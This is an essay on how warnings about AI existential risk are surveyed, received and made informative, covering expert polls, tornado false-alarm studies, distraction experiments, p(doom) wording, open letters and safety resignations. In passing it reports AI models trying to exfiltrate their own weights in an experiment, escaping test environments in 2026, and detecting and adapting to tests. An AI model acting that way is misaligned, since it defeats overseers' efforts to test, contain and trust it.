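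The second answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, but it was twice as high. Each person saw only one of the first three questions, so the inconsistency was in the group's answers, not in any individual's. Perhaps naming a specific cause made disaster easier to imagine.

Questions about timing produced a much bigger gap. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median forecast for a 50% chance was 2047. They also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, which is nearly the same milestone, and the median was 2116.

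In another team's experiment, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace (2025) doubts in *FAQ* that AI researchers are this confused, because someone who meant one in a million would probably enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She also points out that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, though one might expect careful thought to lower inflated figures.

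The definition of a catastrophe also matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But a catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, both far short of extinction.

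Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at around 50 per cent before the event began, compared with the researchers' median of 5 per cent. Slightly different wording and the considerable advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about extinction are also more likely to be worried about it.

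Finally, the organisers of a survey can misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that such progress had happened, and the average answer was 23 per cent. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow could have given that answer if they expected some colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the wording after a critic noticed the error.

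The median of 5 per cent is also weaker evidence of researchers' engagement than it seems. Only about 10 per cent of the respondents in 2023 had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace found that the median was also 5 per cent among those who had thought about them little or very little, a group that included people who couldn't remember ever having done so. As she says, this means committed worriers didn't produce the result. But it also means researchers can report a substantial risk of extinction after almost no thought, and some may not have had an estimate until they took the survey.

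When the survey did explain an argument, many respondents took it seriously. After reading Russell's warning that an advanced AI could do exactly what people asked and still miss what they meant, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. Of those asked, 55 per cent said people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. It seems that quite a few researchers take the danger seriously but think other people worry about it for bad reasons.

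### Agreement over time

Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers nearly the same questions over several years. The share who wanted society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT and the public statements of 2023, at a time when researchers could still be ridiculed for talking about extinction.

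Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, public warnings multiplied, but the share of researchers who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent. So the new warnings probably didn't come about because researchers in general had privately become more worried. They may have come from people who had been worried for years and now felt able to say so, or from people who joined in without much conviction. These figures are also old. As of October 2025, Grace had not published the results of the 2024 survey, and AI has changed so much since 2023 that researchers may now think differently.

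No study has followed the same researchers for several years and recorded both what they say publicly about AI risk and how deeply they have engaged with the arguments, so nobody has directly measured dilution among researchers. Field's study tested people's vocabulary only once. Grace and colleagues draw a new sample for each survey and rely on respondents' own reports of how much they have thought about the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute returns to the same experts, but to collect their forecasts.

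### Trust and shared vocabulary

Without such measurements, people in AI safety have to judge one another by what they can see, and published research helps them less than it could. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine had a substantial discussion of their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. One person coded all ten, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

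Independent checks are especially important in this field because safety researchers often want to show that a system will *not* do something. That is harder to prove than an ability like maths, which a high test score demonstrates. A model could pass any number of safety tests and still cause a disaster, and it might behave better when it is being tested. *Epistemic Norms* therefore proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, with a scoring system that funders and journals could use. Following the code would make a researcher's claims easier for others to check, though it wouldn't prove that a model was safe.

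For now, people often rely on whom they already know. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on somebody he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". To join the Alignment Forum, a website where many safety researchers publish, a person has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and as more strangers apply, it becomes more tempting to look for familiar names and words.

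When few people outside the field had heard of instrumental convergence, someone who used the term correctly had probably read the literature. Now a newcomer can learn to use it from a chatbot in ten minutes. A researcher like Barto, who describes the same problems in the language of reinforcement learning, may still sound like an outsider. A group that judges people by whether they use its vocabulary risks overrating the newcomer and underrating Barto.

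Researchers have good reasons to work in a close circle. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Reviewers in computer science are also overworked, and some use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Colleagues who trust each other and share a vocabulary can skip the publication process and start arguing about the details.

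But they may also hear too few objections from outside. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who fear that studies of "scheming" AI systems, which pursue hidden goals, could repeat the errors made fifty years ago by people trying to teach apes language. Researchers who expect rogue behaviour may read too much into what a model does, especially when the same few people write most of the papers. Shared funding also connects the field. Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from within the same circle.

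Researchers in AI safety may know the arguments for worry thoroughly but the arguments against it much less well. In Field's survey, the safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about ordinary machine learning, whose researchers are best placed to correct them. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

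## Do repeated warnings wear out the public or distract it from other harms?

Most people outside the field learn about the dangers of AI from headlines, and there have been many since 2023. Repeated warnings could do harm in three ways. People may stop believing the warnings when no disaster follows (disbelief), still believe them but stop reacting (fatigue), or react so strongly that they neglect other problems, such as biased algorithms or lost jobs (distraction).

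Researchers have directly tested only whether AI warnings distract from other harms. Experiments found little sign of this in individuals, but they don't show whether warnings distract governments and funders. The concern that people will stop believing repeated warnings rests mainly on an analogy with tornado warnings, and studies of those warnings have had conflicting results. The claim that people will tire of warnings also rests on analogy, and public worry about AI was still growing in the autumn of 2026.

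### Crying wolf

In 2023, just after many prominent scientists and executives had warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, a member of the AI safety community told colleagues that they might have succeeded in raising the alarm too soon. The argument assumed that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away. If so, the public would until then see the benefits of AI and its ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of natural resources, now does to many people. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would be embarrassed just as the real danger began and their support mattered most.

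As a remedy, the writer proposed saying openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, that it could well take more than a decade, and that the work had to start anyway. The writer also advised befriending AI ethics researchers, who would probably look like the ones who had been right.

Some colleagues doubted that the public would lose interest, because AI would keep doing impressive things. Another replied that impressive products would make matters worse, because people would enjoy them, see no large-scale harm and conclude that the doomers had tried to slow down something wonderful. There has been little sign of the predicted embarrassment so far, but the past three years hardly test the prediction, because it was about slow progress and progress has been fast.

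Critics accused people worried about AI of crying wolf long before 2028. Kevin Roose, chairing a panel of technologists, said people had started to discount the predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the panel, said people had once thought the same of everything from trains to electricity. Another member of the community then checked both complaints.

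The historical comparisons are poor. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared electricity after overhead wires killed several people, but the search found nobody who had expected either to end the world. Some members of the public did think that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists had investigated this and ruled it out. The "millennium bug", a flaw in computers that stored years as two digits, caused little trouble largely because programmers had spent more than a decade fixing it.

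With AI, by contrast, many of the experts are worried. That is a fair answer to Guo, but the list contained only comparisons that sceptics like to make. It left out *The Limits to Growth*, in which researchers raised the alarm using a computer model.

To check the other complaint, the same writer asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false. None of the replies contained one. Geoffrey Hinton, a frequent target, had said in 2023 that AI would become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can show that he was wrong before 2043. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers held similar views.

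The replies did include some proposals that looked too strict in hindsight. The Future Society, a nonprofit, had suggested heavy controls on models trained with at least 10²³ operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. Meta had already given away a model that used more. A group can propose a rule as a precaution without predicting harm. But a person who hears that a model needs strict controls, and then uses it to write emails for two years, may not care about the difference.

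People can also mislead without making a prediction. One popular account said that Anthropic had caught its model trying to steal its own weights, but didn't mention that researchers had set up the situation as an experiment. One critic of the account argued that people can cry wolf by leaving things out, even if they never tell a literal lie.

### How much a quiet year proves

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against most warnings about AI. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real, meaning that AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a 50 per cent chance that there is no danger. After one quiet year, the listener should lower the chance that the danger is real to 49.5 per cent. After ten quiet years, it should still be 45 per cent. If the danger had instead meant even odds of a catastrophe within a year, one quiet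 year would cut the figure to 33 per cent. If the warning had been about a catastrophe at least five years away, a quiet first year would not change the figure.

Listeners may still discount the warnings, sometimes with good reason. Headlines often leave out the date and the probability, so people remember only that someone said AI would kill them and that this hasn't happened. A speaker who never gives a date also can't be proved wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has repeatedly refused to predict when a catastrophe might come. That may be honest, since he thinks AI could start improving itself rapidly at almost any point, but it leaves listeners with no way to check his judgement.

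Warnings of extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to give credit for a correct one. A weather forecaster who has raised several false alarms can regain people's trust when a storm arrives, but a forecaster of extinction can't. People who judge such forecasts only by whether extinction followed will see nothing but false alarms, however good the forecasters are. They can learn more from smaller failures, such as the AI models that escaped their testing environments in the summer of 2026.

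### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates, allowing for other influences on casualties, such as how strong the tornado was and how much notice people got. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more.

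These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe whether people took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways they didn't account for. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, measured behaviour more directly by interviewing people within a month of severe weather. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. Trainor and colleagues estimated that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of acting.

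The people interviewed hardly noticed the false alarms. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency as 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false. False alarms may have made these people less careful, but not because they had kept count. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result and noted that most earlier research on hazards, including hurricanes and floods, had found no such effect.

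A larger study found no such effect for tornadoes either. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where false alarms are especially common. About 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because those who pay attention to warnings notice more of the false ones.

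Trust in the forecasters may matter more than the number of false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true. Another 35 per cent described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them thought the forecasters were lying. People who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer. If people treat AI warnings similarly, the suspicion that executives warn of doom to sell their products could do more damage than years without a disaster.

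The analogy is loose, though. A tornado warning covers a particular place, expires soon and comes with instructions to take shelter, so people who sheltered can see when it was wrong. Warnings about AI seldom have an expiry date or include instructions for ordinary people. As a result, people have fewer chances to see that a warning was wrong, but also less practice in responding to one.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters did this, and as a result missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and short notice caused deaths on a similar scale, so neither policy was clearly better. Forecasters who get the balance wrong can adjust it before the next season. If AI caused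 human extinction, nobody would get another try, which is a reason to accept more false alarms about AI than about tornadoes. But people could use the same reasoning to justify a warning about any far-fetched disaster, so anyone who gives a warning still has to show that the danger is reasonably likely.

### Whether the public is tired of hearing about AI

To detect fatigue, researchers would have to warn the same people repeatedly and see whether they reacted less each time. Studies of AI warnings have mostly looked at a single exposure, or at different people at different times.

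Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, which raise more concern. This may be good advice, but if warnings about extinction never moved people much, they can't have worn people out. The study also came out ten months before the warnings of September 2026.

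Polls taken after those warnings don't suggest a weary public. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an October poll in which 64 per cent held that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry was growing in Britain too.

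Headlines can make such worry sound stronger than it is. In mid-September, Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk". Someone can see a moderate risk without feeling much fear, let alone doing anything about it.

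The national figures also hide a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

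Politics explains why conservatives stopped reacting to the warnings while liberals became much more worried better than fatigue does. Both groups had lived through the same three years of headlines, but prominent investors had spent much of that time telling conservatives that AI safety was an excuse for "woke" regulation. The rise in worry among liberals doesn't prove that the warnings worked, since liberals may have been reacting to the products themselves, to the escapes of that summer or to the power of the companies.

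### Limited worry and limited attention

People who make the distraction argument worry instead that the public and its leaders will take the warnings too seriously. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the argument most fully in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably kill everyone, but think it very unlikely. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. Attention is also limited, and people take cues from each other about where to direct it. So if extinction becomes a global priority, they argue, surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers will get less attention.

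Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to a large asteroid strike. A strike could be catastrophic, but people spend relatively little on preventing one because more likely problems come first. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is similarly unlikely, which the two sides dispute.

Psychologists have a related idea called the finite pool of worry, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so they worry less about other threats when they become more worried about one. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test because it gave nearly everybody a large new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Their answers hardly changed on three of four questions about how serious climate change was.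 On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", ratings fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

The same people may well have talked about climate change less. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British tweets, and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in the following months. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, similarly found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but the evidence for a finite pool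 of worry is limited.

Other studies do find that one worry displaces another. Concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that it also falls during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Newer worries may be easier to displace, and for most people extinction by AI is a much newer worry than climate change was in 2020.

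Limited attention could therefore hurt either side in the argument about AI. Stories about extinction could reduce coverage of biased algorithms, and a war or recession could then reduce coverage of extinction, perhaps just when governments needed to act. People might still worry about AI without talking about it, but politicians mostly respond to what people are talking about. A lapse of attention at the wrong moment could matter more than years of steady concern, because extinction can happen only once.

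### Testing the distraction argument

The pandemic studies compare two unrelated threats, but extinction and biased hiring software are both possible harms from AI, so a story about one might make readers think of the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions in advance, so they couldn't choose a hypothesis to suit the results.

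The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. In February, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm. In May they rated how likely the harms were or how big their impact would be, and in June they rated capability, likelihood and impact. If the distraction argument is right, people who had read about existential risk should have given immediate harms lower ratings than the control group.

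| Effect of reading about existential risk | First tested | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe in both experiments that used the five-point scale. Only one result pointed towards distraction, the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the May experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69, and without the correction three or four would probably look significant by chance. The fall disappeared in the larger June experiment, although that one had no British participants.

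In February, reading about existential risk even made AI seem slightly more capable of immediate harm, but this effect was weaker in June and was not statistically significant after the correction. If real, it would fit the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. The essay also notes that Hoes had announced the findings with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom", so sympathy for the worriers is unlikely to have biased the study.

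In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, so they may not have been picturing human extinction. The ranking seems to have lasted, since Americans in the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 were still much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

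The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people care less about present harms. But participants answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show what happens after years of them. Participants could also rate every danger highly, without having to choose among them as they would with a budget. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

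### Laws and money

Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned about regulators, academics and funders, who do have to choose which harms to prioritise. They write that a rule against publishing powerful models might make it harder for a rogue AI to appear, but could also hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not settle how distraction affects political agendas, funding and regulation.

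In late 2023, someone working in AI governance looked for signs of distraction in policy and funding. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk were related to existential risk. The organisers replied that other international and national processes were already addressing present harms.

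Groups that work on those harms didn't seem to be losing funding. In August 2023, months after the warnings had become front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

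Google searches showed no clear pattern. A statistical model linked greater interest in existential risk to slightly fewer searches about AI and copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League. Searches about most other topics showed no detectable change.

The reviewer admitted that none of this was strong evidence. ChatGPT had made almost everything to do with AI more popular, and work on present harms might have received even more money if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations can also take many months to change their priorities, so a review in 2023 could have come too early to show an effect. The reviewer's job was also closer to existential risk than to present harms.

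Some critics think talk of extinction creates hype that attracts investment, which then draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and more investment doesn't necessarily lead people to neglect present harms. But the paper acknowledges that technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

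The person who did the 2023 review later decided that the argument about distraction wasn't very important, and that the two sides should discuss how large the risks are. Suppose a foundation moved a million dollars from research on biased algorithms to research on alignment. Two people could agree on where the money went but disagree about whether it was well spent or a distraction, because one expects a catastrophe and the other thinks extinction is far-fetched.

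## How can people voice concern so that it tells others something?

People who disagree about the dangers of AI could compare their views more easily if warnings contained more information. Many warnings are just a number, or a sentence that almost anybody could agree with. A speaker can make a warning more informative by being more precise, saying what would change their mind, asking for something specific or giving something up, but people can game all of these methods.

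### Saying what the number refers to

Isaac King complains in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the term hides which question a person is answering. The question may be whether language models can lead to artificial general intelligence at all, whether that would soon lead to superintelligence, or how hard superintelligence would be to align. Suppose two people put p(doom) at 30 per cent. One thinks superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of arriving and would certainly kill everyone. The other thinks it will certainly arrive and has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. The first has more reason to try to stop anyone building it, and the second has more reason to work on alignment.

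People can also agree about the future and give very different numbers, like Alice and Bob in the example from King's comment section. Suppose both of them expect the following:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 5 per cent |
| AI takes power for good, but people survive | 85 per cent |
| Humans stay in charge | 10 per cent |

Alice's 90 per cent covers the first two outcomes and Bob's 5 per cent only the first. Alice concludes that Bob gives humans a 95 per cent chance of staying in charge, when he gives them 10. If each had given one figure for extinction and another for the loss of power, they would have seen that they expected the same future. They could then have argued about Bob's view that AI is worth building even if humans lose power, which is what they actually disagree on.

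King advises dropping the term. With people who understand probability, King would describe exactly which events the number covers. With everyone else, King would use ordinary phrases such as "It's risky", since campaigners persuaded the world to worry about climate change and nuclear war without making probabilities central to their case. A reader objected that "It's risky" invites the reply that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, which is hard to answer without probabilities. King replied that by then the other person has brought up probability, so the worried person no longer seems to be forcing odd numbers on them.

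A p(doom) can be informative even if it could be ten times too high or too low. Another reader thought an error that large made the numbers useless, because any p(doom) could then mean almost anything from 0 to 100 per cent. But the factor of ten should apply to the odds. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times higher are 10 to 9, or 53 per cent, and odds ten times lower are 1 to 90, or about 1 per cent. This range is wide, but it excludes both Yann LeCun's figure and Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

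In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade, which was more precise than most warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compares this with a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which the typical researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of disaster from losing control of AI. The survey question had no time limit and also counted a permanent loss of power, so Hubinger's estimate is a good deal more alarming. Readers could not have known this if he had given only a p(doom) of 10 per cent.

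A precise statement shows what a person is claiming, but anyone can repeat Hubinger's sentence without having worked it out themselves. Follow-up questions help a little. For example, the chance of extinction within a century can't be lower than the chance within a decade, but someone who has never thought about it may give a lower number for the century. These questions are still unreliable, because a well-prepared bluffer would answer them correctly and a tired expert might make a mistake.

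### Saying what would change the speaker's mind

A warning is easier to check if the speaker names the threat, says when it might arrive, and says what would make them more or less worried. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that same month, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That gives a date, but it says only that AI *could* do this, so it wouldn't be proved wrong if the decade ended without a catastrophe. Listeners would learn more if Coxon also said what he expected to see in 2027.

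Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company loses control of an AI system by 2030. She says she would lower this to 10 per cent if independent testers spent a year looking for deception in the leading models and found none, which she thinks is 75 per cent likely. To be consistent, she must also raise her estimate to 50 per cent if the testers do find deception, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20. If she says she would stay at 20 per cent after bad news, her estimate should already be 12.5 per cent. So a speaker who says what evidence would reassure them also commits to becoming more worried if that evidence doesn't appear, and listeners can hold them to it.

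People can game this by choosing an observation that will never come, such as a mathematical proof that every future AI system will be safe, or one so vague that they can later deny it has happened. Writing the prediction down in public makes such denial harder.

But some sincere people will struggle to name any evidence that would reassure them. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models now detect when someone is testing them, and reason about it. If so, a year without any observed deception might mean that the models are honest, or only that they are good at recognising tests. Good behaviour will not much reassure someone who fears an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. They can still say what would help, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its inner workings. If they can't think of anything, listeners can't check whether their worry responds to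 evidence, even if the worry is correct.

### Asking for something

The Statement on AI Risk of 2023 called extinction a global priority but didn't say what anyone should do about it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to last at least until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The statement's website has listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

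| | Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What a signer accepts | The risk of extinction from AI deserves the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war | Nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions |
| What a signer can still do without contradiction | Run a company that is trying to build superintelligence | Build and sell other kinds of AI |

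Neither statement requires a signer to do anything. But the head of an AI company who signed the second would be calling for a ban on the company's own plans, so listeners would learn more from that signature. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei should sign it, because all three have said they would slow down if they could, or wished they had more time. A reader objected that an executive may want everybody to stop but be unwilling to stop alone, and would look like a hypocrite after signing. The reader suggested stating openly that the commitment applies only if the world manages to coordinate. That would be fairer to a sincere executive, but it would also let an insincere one sign without expecting to give anything up, if that executive thought the world would never coordinate.

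Signers also disagree about what the statement asks for. One wrote in Asia Times that it was a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban", rather than for a temporary pause. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, by another signer, calls it a pause. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, argues that it wouldn't pause anything yet. He reads it as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, which the statement's loudest opponents think is years away.

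Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thought the vagueness was the problem. He said any concrete version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it might take a global body with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce. He also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the clause about waiting for proof of safety, because he didn't see how existing research could continue in practice under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

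Tegmark is right that people can agree on an aim before they agree on a plan. But when someone signs a statement of a broad aim, others learn little about which plan the signer would accept. A demand with a date is harder to reinterpret. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Someone who supports that has to accept going without its benefits for fourteen years, including any cures it might have found.

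Others also learn less from a demand when the speaker's employer supports it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 open letter about slowing AI development, so their employees took little risk by signing it.

It is harder to tell what people think when they don't sign a statement. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* describes an attempt to get alignment researchers to sign one sentence in favour of banning superintelligence. Some who agreed with the sentence still declined because they disliked an ambiguous word, wanted it to mention their own main concern, thought policy was outside their expertise, or didn't want to be exposed. The post suggests that nervous researchers could promise to sign once a certain number of their peers had done so. This would give the public a better idea of how many experts favour a ban, but each signature would be weaker evidence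 of conviction because signing alongside others takes less courage.

### Giving something up

Coxon gave up money to support his warning. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and had presumably kept their shares.

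Michael Spence argued, in the case of education, that a sacrifice is informative if it is harder to make for people who lack the quality it is supposed to show. Giving up shares passes this test quite well, because shares that will pay out over many years are worth less to someone who expects everybody to be dead by 2030 than to someone who expects a long retirement.

Unvested shares are also worth less to someone who thinks the price is too high. In *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), Andrew Ho explains that he left OpenAI after eight months because he thought AI companies were tremendously overvalued. He still had $700,000 of OpenAI shares. Someone with his opinion could give up unvested shares without feeling he had lost much, even if he didn't fear extinction at all. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could still profit if talk of doom raises the value of AI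 companies. But he also said that OpenAI was acting irresponsibly, which would be an odd way to raise the value of his shares.

A resignation is even harder to interpret because of the attention it brings. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. That attention could be worth far more than shares to someone who wants to change policy, but also to someone who just wants to be famous.

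To judge the motive, listeners should ask how much attention a person could have expected, not how much they got. Suppose a researcher would lose $500,000 in shares by leaving, but fame would bring $2 million in book deals and job offers. If one public resignation in twenty makes someone famous, the expected gain is $100,000, far less than the shares are worth. But after seeing what happened to Coxon, the next researcher might think the chance is one in three. The expected gain is then about $667,000, so even someone who isn't worried could expect to profit by leaving. A resignation that attracts a lot of attention therefore makes later ones less convincing as signs of concern.

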